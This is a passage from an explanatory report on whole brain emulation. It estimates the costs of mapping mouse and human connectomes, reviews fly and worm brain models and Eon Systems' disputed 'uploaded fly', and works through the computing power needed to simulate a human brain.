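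Those proofreading costs look realistic for the methods of the time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that proofreading the local branches of a large mouse neuron costs about $400, for 40 hours of work at $10 an hour. At that price, proofreading all 70 million neurons would cost $28 billion. Many neurons are simpler, so the total should be lower.

In 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing system that could change these numbers. It proposes many ways to join the fragments of a neuron, and a separate network trained on thousands of checked neurons scores how plausible each result looks. On high-quality images it raised proofreading speed 84-fold, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would need about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 working years. At $10 an hour, that would cost $74 million. Zanichelli and colleagues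 caution that the result still has to be confirmed on other kinds of images.

Schons now thinks that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER could deliver a mouse map in about five years for $100 million, though the same essay elsewhere puts the cost of the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions. Either price is far below Wellcome's. Both estimates rely on techniques that, in the case of LICONN and the barcodes, researchers have tried on at most a few hundredths of a cubic millimetre of tissue.

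The projects under way are more modest. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme to develop tools for mapping whole brains. A Harvard-led team received $33 million to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus. Changes in the agency's priorities seem to have disrupted funding in early 2025, but the technical work has apparently continued. The Allen Institute plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of connected mouse brain regions in five years, using two 91-beam microscopes. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for the female fly map, told The Transmitter about a $19 million effort to do smaller comparative projects for scientists who lack the equipment, rather than attempt another "Mount Everest" connectome.

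### Scaling up to a human

The most explicit estimate for a human brain comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the online forum LessWrong by a writer who posts as djbinder. It is a back-of-the-envelope calculation that relies heavily on the 2025 report. For electron microscopy at 10 nanometres, with machines averaging 200 million voxels a second, the sum is:

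500 mm³ of mouse brain = 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> voxels

5 × 10<sup>17</sup> voxels ÷ (2 × 10<sup>8</sup> voxels per second) = 2.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 80 microscope-years

80 microscope-years × 2,400 = about 190,000 microscope-years for a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues calculated that 20 microscopes would take four years to scan a mouse brain. Nobody has done this, although Djbinder writes as if someone had. The total of 80 microscope-years is close to Wellcome's 100, which is 20 microscopes running for five years. But extrapolating from the Allen Institute's plans, Zanichelli and colleagues also arrive at 40 to 50 microscopes for five years, or 200 to 250 microscope-years per mouse. At that rate a human brain would take 480,000 to 600,000 microscope-years, so 190,000 is probably a minimum for machines of this speed.

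Djbinder puts the cost of this route at around $100 billion, which looks low. If imaging costs rise in proportion to brain volume, Wellcome's figure of $200 million to $300 million for a mouse implies $480 billion to $720 billion for a human, excluding proofreading. Buying tens of thousands of microscopes would probably lower the price of each, but no factory makes nearly that many.

Expansion microscopy looks much cheaper in theory. One LICONN microscope could image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. ExA-SPIM records voxels 56 times faster. If it could do so on tissue prepared for LICONN, the total would drop to about 16,000 microscope-years. These microscopes cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so 16,000 of them would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion and could finish the scan in a year. Djbinder estimates that preparing the tissue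 would also require 1,000 to 2,000 workers.

That estimate assumes that the faster optics would keep their speed at a much finer resolution, and it covers only one round of imaging. Djbinder notes that each round can show four to six kinds of protein. A map that identified 20 kinds would need four or five rounds, which raises the total to between 64,000 and 80,000 microscope-years. The volume of material is also a problem, because a 1.2-litre brain that swells 16-fold in every direction becomes about 4,900 litres of gel.

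Schons estimates a much higher price for a human map made with the newer methods, about $100 billion for the first and tens of billions for each one after that. The estimate simply multiplies the cost of a mouse map by 1,000. The same essay suggests tens of billions for the first complete human emulation, which would have to include a map, so Schons must expect prices to fall further. The gap between $4 billion and $100 billion reflects how little anyone knows about running these methods on an industrial scale. The lower figure is best read as the price of the microscopes if everything works.

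Storing a human brain scan would be expensive, but it wouldn't require a new technology. At 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, the images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or 2 to 2.8 trillion gigabytes. That is more than a tenth of the roughly 16 zettabytes of digital storage that existed worldwide in 2025. But researchers have compressed electron microscope images 128-fold without harming the tracing of neurons. The same compression would reduce a human scan to about 16 to 22 exabytes, several times what most large commercial data centres hold. To finish the scan in a year, the microscopes would have to send out about 5 terabits of compressed data a second. Google has moved data more than 2,000 times faster than that within a data centre.

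The map itself would be small enough for an ordinary data centre. Djbinder allows about 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses to record its connections, strength, type and position. That comes to about 2 petabytes, roughly a millionth the size of the raw images.

Proofreading is further out of reach than imaging. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected in the human sample, and djbinder applies that rate to the whole brain:

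86 billion neurons × 3.5 hours = about 300 billion hours

Checking the wiring of a whole human brain by hand would take 300 billion hours at the rate measured in a thin slab of brain tissue. That is a year of full-time work for 150 million people, and it would cost $3 trillion at $10 an hour. The true figure could be higher or lower. Many branches left the slab within a fraction of a millimetre, and nobody had to follow them further. If each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons took 40 hours, as large mouse neurons do, the cortex alone would take 640 billion hours. But 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and makes up about a tenth of its volume. Most of them are small and should be quicker to check.

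At PATHFINDER's speed, a whole human brain would take about 18 billion hours, or 9 million working years. That is still impossible in practice, but another two improvements of the same size would reduce it to about 1,300 working years, which a large project could manage. Schons reports that many experts expect automation to solve proofreading soon. This seems reasonable, because every neuron that people correct becomes training data for the next program. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the total cost would also have to fall to about one cent per neuron. Mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and about $100 in recent work on small animals, while proofreading alone costs about $1,000 for a mouse neuron.

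Better software won't remove the laboratory work. Djbinder estimates that chemical preparation would take several weeks no matter how many machines were available. Imaging could go faster only with more microscopes and more people to prepare the tissue.

### One chance to scan each brain

No method can read the wiring of a living brain. Light scatters in tissue, so a microscope with micrometre resolution reaches only about a millimetre deep in a living animal. Functional MRI covers the whole brain, but its voxels are at best about 100 micrometres wide, thousands of times wider than a synaptic gap. Djbinder also doubts that any known physical channel could carry petabytes of information out of a living brain without damaging the brain.

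The methods that work destroy the brain, starting with the fixatives. Some methods then use an ion beam to vaporise each layer after the microscope has recorded it, while others use a diamond knife inside the microscope to shave off slices that are then discarded. Expansion microscopy breaks up the natural structure of the proteins so that the gel holding the tissue can stretch. If researchers later discovered that the model needed a protein they hadn't stained, or finer detail in one region, they might have nothing left to examine.

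Some methods make mistakes easier to correct than others. Laboratories that collect slices on tape or silicon wafers can keep them, image them again and sometimes apply new stains. X-ray imaging can leave a sample intact for a later scan by another method. Neither approach can recover what the fixatives washed away or what the neurons were doing while the brain was alive, and the wiring alone doesn't determine how they behaved.

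The loss matters most for a copy of a particular person. An emulation that only needed general intelligence could take some missing values from other brains, and Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people. The wiring would be harder to combine, because the neurons of two human brains don't correspond one to one. Djbinder therefore argues that researchers should scan and emulate at least one whole mouse, and plausibly many, before they attempt a human brain.

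## Turning a wiring diagram into a working brain model

To simulate a brain from its connectome, a computer also needs rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how strongly each synapse affects the next cell. The second premise of the speed argument is that researchers can supply these rules. So far they can predict some simple reflexes of a fruit fly, but they can't reproduce the full behavior of any animal, even a worm with 302 neurons.

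### What a wiring map leaves out

Much of what a model needs is chemical, so most scans miss it.

| Missing property | What it does | What a scan reveals about it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of a synapse | Excites or inhibits the next cell | Software can often predict it in flies |
| Strength of a synapse | Sets how far the next cell's voltage moves | Size and number of synapses are a rough guide |
| Ion channels | Determine when and how a neuron fires | Very little |
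| Gap junctions | Carry current directly between cells | Visible in worm scans, but not in the main fly scan |
| Neuromodulators | Change how whole circuits respond, as dopamine does | Very little |
| Signals outside synapses | Drift to cells that have no wired connection | Nothing |
| Glia (non-neuronal cells) | Regulate the neurons' chemical surroundings | Their shape, but not their effects |
| Learning rules | Change the strength of synapses with use | Nothing |

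Even a connection's sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits, can be misleading. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a worm neuron called AFD. It has the molecular equipment to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but it excites AIY because it also signals with peptides (small protein-like molecules). Some mammalian neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory chemicals.

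A synapse's strength is easier to estimate from a picture. In 2021, Holler and colleagues recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex and measured how much a spike in one raised the voltage of the other. They then found the same synapses with an electron microscope and measured their size. Strength was proportional to size, so a sufficiently detailed scan could supply approximate strengths for connections of that kind. The experiment covered one type of neuron in one part of the cortex, and the relationship may differ elsewhere.

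### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The best evidence that wiring goes a long way comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They modelled 127,400 neurons from the map of the female fly brain. Every neuron followed the same equations and differed only in its connections and in whether it excited or inhibited others. The equations describe a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron that adds up its inputs, leaks back towards rest and spikes at a fixed threshold:

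dv/dt = (g − (v − v<sub>rest</sub>)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the drive from its inputs. The resting voltage is −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When an upstream neuron spikes, g changes 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two cells, rising if the input is excitatory and falling if it is inhibitory. The neuron spikes and resets when v reaches −45 millivolts.

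A resting neuron's voltage therefore has to rise by 7 millivolts for it to fire. Synaptic input fades faster than the voltage can respond, so a single burst would have to arrive through about 160 synapses at once. Fewer synapses are enough when spikes repeat, because their effects add up.

The team adjusted only one number, the 0.275. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

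The team then activated 106 types of neuron, one at a time, in the model and in living flies. In the flies they used optogenetics, which uses light to make genetically modified neurons fire.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Always predicting "no extension" would have scored 87%, so a more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that cause extension, with only one false positive. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, the model was right 91% of the time. Without this screen of 106 types, its accuracy was 84%.

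Two other results are harder to dismiss. Researchers had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding except when the sugar was strong, and experiments on flies confirmed this. In the second result, sugar activated MN9 in every simulation that used the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 that used randomly shuffled strengths.

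The model has other weaknesses. About 24% of the fly's neurons use glutamate, which can excite or inhibit, and the team assumed it always inhibits. When they made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the screen's false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 16%. The model's neurons are also silent until something stimulates them, so switching on an inhibitory neuron by itself has no effect. The team thinks this may be why the model failed on the Phantom cell type, which may work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model also failed on Usnea, another cell type, which seems to rely on peptides. Each simulation lasted one second. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are probably wrong.

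### Same wiring, different settings

When researchers can't measure a neuron's settings, they can sometimes find them by training a model. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built from the wiring of 64 cell types that help a fly see motion, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type shared settings, which left only 734 unknown values instead of more than a million. The team trained these values with standard deep-learning methods until the network could estimate how things were moving in video clips.

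The training used no recordings of neural activity, so recordings from 26 earlier studies could serve as a test. The median prediction of the ten best models was right for all 32 cell types already known to respond more to light or to dark. The models also identified the neurons known to detect motion. A network with the real wiring but random settings still predicted the preference for light or dark correctly, but did poorly on the direction of motion.

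The team trained 50 versions from different starting points, and they didn't all learn the same mechanism. A neuron called T4c responds to upward motion in living flies, but in the model it responded most to upward motion in some versions, to downward motion in others, and to no particular direction in the rest. Average error on the training task was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a difference of less than half a percent. Someone choosing a model by task error alone could easily have picked one in which T4c responded to the wrong direction.

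The same thing happens in much smaller circuits. In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit that drives rhythmic movements in a crustacean's stomach, varying the strength of the synapses and the properties of the cells. More than 400,000 versions produced a rhythm like that of a living animal, often with very different settings. The same wiring in a crab can also support several possible circuits, because neuromodulators can strengthen or select some of its connections.

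If many settings work, builders who want a general intelligence don't need to find the exact values in one person's brain, but they do need a way to tell when the settings work. Lappalainen and colleagues could train their model because they knew what the circuit was for. Nobody can write down the task of a whole human brain in that way, and a model trained only on someone's behaviour would have the same weakness as the language model trained on a diary.

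Better measurements would narrow the choice. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this by trying to recover the activity of artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits from their wiring. The typical correlation between recovered and true activity was 0.85 when each neuron connected to 10% of its possible partners, but only 0.38 when it connected to 80%. Adding even noisy estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case. Real brains are sparsely connected, which helps, and if a synapse's size predicts its strength, as Holler and colleagues found, a good scan could also provide those estimates.

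### The worm that nobody has emulated

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate. Its wiring has been public since 1986. Models built on that wiring and placed in virtual bodies now reproduce some behaviours, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but nobody has faithfully emulated the whole worm. Some researchers model only part of its nervous system. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, for example, covers a core group of neurons that control forward and backward crawling.

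Randi and colleagues directly tested how well the worm's wiring predicts its signals. In 113 worms, they used light to activate one neuron at a time and watched the other neurons in the head for changes in calcium, a sign of activity. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. Many pairs with direct synapses between them showed no response.

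The team also built a model from the wiring and compared its predictions with the measurements. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But the overall fit was below 0, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The team then used a computer to find the best strength and sign for every known connection. The fit improved but was still poor, so missing strengths and signs can't be the whole explanation.

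Signals that travel outside the synapses partly explain the mismatch between the worm's wiring and its neural signals. The team repeated the experiment on mutant worms that can't properly release peptides and some other chemical messengers. The mutants' signals matched the wiring better, though still not well. In 53 pairs of neurons, a signal passed between the two in normal worms but not in mutants, which suggests that it travelled entirely outside the synapses. Some of these signals arrived in less than a second, so modellers can't treat them only as a slow background influence.

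The experiment has its own weaknesses. The worms were immobilised, and the genetic modifications had slowed their crawling, typically to a fifth of the usual speed or less. Some of the mismatch could also come from wrong assumptions in the model about how worm neurons behave. Chemicals can also drift across a worm's head far more easily than across a human brain, although mammals have the same kinds of peptides and receptors.

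Wiring predicts much more in the fly than in the worm, but the tests were different. Shiu and colleagues mostly made yes-or-no predictions about well-studied pathways under strong stimulation. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response in thousands of arbitrary pairs of neurons. An emulation would have to pass a test closer to the worm one, because a person's behaviour depends on far more than a few strong reflexes.

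The measured signals predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. That is a good reason to measure function as well as structure, but the method won't scale to the human brain. At the experiment's rate of one neuron every 30 seconds, activating each neuron once would take about 82,000 years.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed an image of a flickering brain beside a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and claimed "91% behavior accuracy".

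Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how it worked. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds of brain time. The software then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and passes the commands to a virtual body. The body moves for 15 milliseconds and the loop starts again.

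| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Wiring of the brain | The map of a real fly |
| Signs of the synapses | Software predictions |
| Effect of each synapse | The one number that Shiu's team tuned |
| Shape of the body | An X-ray scan of a fly |
| Vision | Lappalainen's trained model, with little effect on behaviour so far |
| Links from senses to brain and from brain to body | Settings that Eon partly chose by hand |
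| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord | Missing |
| Learning, hunger and hormones | Largely missing |

The brain model therefore sends commands such as "forward" or "turn", and the controllers convert these into movements of the six legs. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon uses a handful of them.

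Andregg did not explain the 91%. It probably comes from Shiu and colleagues, who reported the same accuracy for their 164 predictions, since Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering. If so, it describes the brain model before it had a virtual body, and mostly reflects how well the model predicted whether activating a given neuron triggers a given response, not how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matches a real fly's. Announcement text on Human Progress's website credits the earlier model with 95%, which matches the result of the screen of 106 cell types.

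Scientists objected mainly to the word "uploaded". In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, said the behaviour should be tested against real data with clearly defined measures. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said Eon was "not even close" to capturing the full brain, because the model lacked details such as neurotransmitters and connection strength. Nayebi's criticism goes a little too far, since the model includes predicted transmitters and uses the number of synapses as a stand-in for strength, although it has no measurements of either.

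A more basic problem is that the video can't show how much the brain model contributes. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script could produce much the same result by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body already programmed to walk can turn even badly timed signals into normal-looking steps. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants developers to check whether a model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's.

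Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues connected a model of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained a separate network to translate between the two. The fly walked, even though a worm's nervous system doesn't control legs. Their paper, *The digital sphinx*, argues that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, because all the learning took place in the translator. One reviewer asked them to test that claim by shuffling the wiring. The experiment also didn't replicate Eon's system, because Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to do so.

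Shiu's earlier shuffling test showed that the fly's wiring matters to the brain model, but Eon has not published an equivalent test for the fly with a body. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu conceded that the result was not a full copy of a fly and suggested calling it "a digital twin or an embodied model". The result also falls short of the 2025 team's definition of a minimal brain emulation, which requires a model to represent the diversity of cell types, whereas Shiu's model uses the same equations and settings for every neuron.

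The release of the male fly's connectome led to another wave of videos in which fly brains appeared to play Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined the systems with available code and found that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber system had learned a single track and made little use of its visual input.

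### Why a fixed map can't learn

Andregg acknowledged that Eon's fly can't form long-term memories. This is because the model's equations update each neuron's voltage and drive but never change the strengths of the synapses. When a stimulus ends, the drive disappears almost completely within 25 milliseconds and the voltage returns to rest within about 100. After that, the model holds no trace of the stimulus unless neurons in a loop keep one another firing.

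The model's inability to change its synapses hardly matters for a reflex. A fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis too quickly for any lasting synaptic change to play a part, and many routine behaviours could continue for minutes without one. But a living fly that repeatedly smells an odour just before an electric shock learns to avoid the odour, while the model would respond to the hundredth pairing exactly as it did to the first.

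A human emulation with fixed synapses might be able to follow a conversation, because people keep the last few sentences in mind partly through continuing neural activity. But it would not remember the conversation the next day, which at a speed-up of a million would come in less than a tenth of a second of real time. Such a mind could spend a subjective year on a problem without being able to build on what it worked out in the first hour.

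To learn, a model needs a rule for changing each strength, w:

new w = old w + h(activity of both neurons, chemical state)

A scan can at best supply w at the moment of death. The rule h describes how w changes, which a single scan can't show. Nobody can scan the same synapse before and after learning, because the scan destroys it. Researchers can instead stimulate neurons in living tissue and watch their connections strengthen or weaken, but they have to repeat the work for different cell types, patterns of spikes and neuromodulators. They can also compare the brains of trained and untrained animals, though any two brains differ in many ways unrelated to the training.

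Large-scale recordings of living brains would help pin down a model's settings. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers can now follow the activity of about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. But no method has captured individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, and data on both activity and wiring from the same animal are extremely rare. The team also cautions that passive recording is often not enough, so researchers have to interfere with the neurons and observe the effects.

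The task may be smaller than the number of synapses suggests. If all neurons of one type follow the same learning rules, researchers could measure the rules in other brains and apply them to the scanned one. Lappalainen's model used a similar shortcut for its 734 settings. But the shortcut works only if researchers classify neurons finely enough. When the team merged the cell types into three broad groups (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the model did no better than one with random settings.

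An emulation also has to start with what the original brain had already learned. In 2025, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists on how the brain stores long-term memories. About 70% agreed that it stores them mainly in the pattern of connections and the strength of synapses, which a good enough scan might capture. But their median estimate of the chance of extracting memories from a static picture of the brain's structure was only about 40%, and individual answers varied widely. These are opinions about something nobody has tried. Extracting memories matters even if the aim is a general intelligence and not a copy of a particular person, because an emulation without childhood memories would still need language and arithmetic, which the original brain also had to learn.

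## How much computation and memory one brain needs

The third premise of the speed argument is that existing hardware can store and run a brain model. Whether it can do this for one brain in real time depends mostly on how much detail the model has to include about each cell. By the arithmetic alone, one of today's largest supercomputers could run a model that tracks spikes and membrane voltages. A model that also tracked the chemistry inside every cell would need thousands of times more chips than the world has.

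Researchers usually measure computing power in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 67 trillion of them a second on its general-purpose circuits. Its other circuits reach about 1,000 trillion (10<sup>15</sup>) a second, but they only multiply dense grids of numbers, which suit AI models better than brains. Even a neuron with 10,000 synapses connects to only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so nearly every entry in a grid of the brain's connections would be zero.

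### What one neuron costs

The cheapest spiking neuron in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the kind in Shiu's fly model. Its general equation is:

T × dv/dt = −(v − v<sub>rest</sub>) + R × I

This is the fly model's equation for the voltage, v, with the input written as the current from the synapses, I, times the resistance of the membrane, R. T sets how slowly the voltage leaks back to rest. A computer solves the equation in small steps:

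new v = a × v + b × I + c

The computer calculates the constants a, b and c once, at the start. Each step then takes five operations, made up of two multiplications, two additions and a check against the firing threshold. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reached the same count in 2004, using steps of one millisecond. With steps of 0.1 millisecond, the computation rises to about 50 FLOP per millisecond.

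The Hodgkin-Huxley model needs more computation because it represents the ion channels that produce a spike. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published it in 1952, after experiments on the giant nerve fibre of a squid. It calculates the voltage and how far the sodium and potassium channels have opened. Izhikevich counted about 120 operations per step and used steps of 0.1 millisecond, which comes to 1,200 FLOP per millisecond. That is 240 times as many as the simpler neuron needs, because each step takes 24 times as many operations and there are ten times as many steps.

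A multi-compartment neuron model repeats the calculation for each segment. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a detailed model to need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as a single-compartment one. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five segments may be enough in many situations.

| Neuron model | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons, without synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire, 1 ms steps | 5 | 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
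| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 1 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | 3,450 | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 1,000 to 10,000 compartments | 1.2 to 12 million | 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> |

The five-compartment figure comes from the 2025 team's data. It is less than five times the single-compartment figure because the team counted fewer operations per segment.

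Izhikevich's own model takes little computation, yet it reproduces 21 of the features of real neurons on his list, compared with 19 for Hodgkin-Huxley and 3 for integrate-and-fire. But it contains no ion channels, so it can't directly represent what happens when a drug blocks one. The computation it requires can also rise to hundreds or thousands of FLOP per millisecond when modellers need high accuracy.

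Nobody knows which of these models is good enough. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) collects tests of how well various models predict a neuron's behaviour. In one, experimenters injected random currents into cells in a dish, and an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold predicted about 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell (the main excitatory cell of the cortex) and 82% of those of another type. Experimenters often inject current straight into the cell body in such tests, which bypasses the branches where a neuron normally combines its inputs.

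Other results suggest that neurons are more complicated. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network with seven layers to accurately imitate a detailed model of one pyramidal cell. Carlsmith estimates that running this network or similar ones takes 10<sup>7</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per cell, which would be roughly 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for a whole brain. A smaller network or a better-chosen equation might do the same job with less computation.

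### Adding up a whole brain

Most estimates for a whole brain have this form:

FLOP/s = neurons × FLOP/s per neuron + synapses × FLOP per update × updates per second

Some writers leave out the first term. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) gives 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s for a fruit fly, assuming 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10 spikes a second, with the caveat that this ignores the computation inside each neuron. Simulating all 139,255 neurons in the mapped female fly brain with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, or 170 times as much.

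For a human, the best-documented sum is the 2025 team's "moderately complex" case. It has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and synapses that weaken when they fire repeatedly and recover within seconds. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo by djbinder, takes the figures from the team's data repository:

8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> neurons × 3.45 × 10<sup>6</sup> FLOP/s = 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s

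1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses × 8 FLOP × 10,000 updates per second = 1.36 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s

Total = about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s

Synapses account for 98% of the computation. The model has no lasting plasticity, so the total is the computation needed to emulate a brain that can't form long-term memories.

Reaching that total would take the general-purpose circuits of about 209,000 H100s. The 100,000 H100s with which the AI company xAI first built its Colossus cluster supply about half of it on those circuits, or nearly all of it if the model can use 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a human emulation would not be beyond Colossus, but their figure for the cluster counts the matrix circuits.

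Real simulations also waste much of a machine's capacity. In 2006, Djurfeldt and colleagues ran a similar model on an IBM supercomputer, with 22 million six-compartment neurons and 11 billion synapses. The machine had a nominal capacity of 11.5 trillion FLOP/s and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, according to Sandberg and Bostrom. At that efficiency, running the model in real time would require about 6 million FLOP/s of capacity per synapse, nearly 80 times the 80,000 in the sum above. Software has improved since, but the sum is best treated as a minimum for this kind of model.

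### Why the estimates differ by powers of ten

| Estimate | What the computer has to do | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, central figure | Match the brain's performance on tasks, by any method | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 4 | Model spiking neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | Model five compartments per neuron | 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 5 | Model about one compartment per synapse | 10<sup>22</sup> |
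| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 6 | Also model 100 chemicals in each of 10<sup>16</sup> compartments | 10<sup>25</sup> |

Participants in the 2007 workshop mostly favoured levels 4 to 6, which gives the roadmap's range of 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>. The number of things to update and the work each one takes contribute about equally to the spread. Level 4 has 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, while level 6 has 10<sup>18</sup> chemical concentrations, each needing 100 times as much work per step as a synapse and ten times as many steps.

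These figures are rough, and some don't follow from their own inputs. Carlsmith noticed that the level 4 entry looks inconsistent, because 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each using 10 FLOP per step at 1,000 steps a second, need 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second, not 10<sup>18</sup>. The level 5 entry seems too high, because 10<sup>15</sup> compartments at 1,000 FLOP per millisecond each need 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second. Sandberg and Bostrom call the estimates "quite debatable".

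The 2025 figure is far below the roadmap's level 5 figure, although both models represent ion channels. The 2025 model has five compartments for each of 86 billion neurons, or 430 billion in total, and the roadmap has more than 2,000 times as many. If the fine branches of a neuron do a lot of independent computing, the roadmap's figure is nearer the truth.

At level 6, the arithmetic alone would take about 150 billion H100s. According to a forecast that djbinder uses, the world's stock of AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026.

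Carlsmith instead estimates the computing power that would be enough to do what people can do, such as write software or review a scientific paper, whether or not the machine works like a brain. Carlsmith compares this to looking at a steel bridge and asking how many bricks would be enough to build another bridge across the same river.

The main calculation behind the estimate still starts from the brain. It takes 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, 0.1 to 1 spike a second at each, and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike:

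lowest: 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.1 × 1 = 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s

highest: 10<sup>15</sup> × 1 × 100 = 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s

Carlsmith thinks this range could also cover learning and the decision to fire, and judges it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough, given the right software. He puts the chance that the task needs more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at under 10%. One reason is that the brain runs on about 20 watts, which would allow roughly 10<sup>22</sup> bit erasures a second at the minimum energy physics requires for each. This limit doesn't apply to an emulation, because a computer may need many operations to imitate one chemical event.

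A single H100 reaches 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on its matrix circuits, but Carlsmith's figure doesn't show that one chip can already run a human brain. The estimate depends on the "right software", which might be very hard to create and need not reproduce anyone's neurons. The 2025 team's figure is much more relevant to emulation.

### Skipping the idle synapses

Most of the gap between 10<sup>15</sup> and 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> comes from how often the computer updates a synapse. Carlsmith counts work only when a spike arrives, which happens about once a second at most. The 2025 calculation uses 10,000 updates a second, whether or not a spike has arrived.

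The estimate of a low firing rate is fairly secure, because spikes use a lot of energy. In 2003, Peter Lennie calculated that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

Memory bandwidth limits constant updating even more than arithmetic does. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, reading all 170 trillion of them 10,000 times a second means moving 2.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes a second, so this would take nine million chips. Reusing data might cut that number tenfold.

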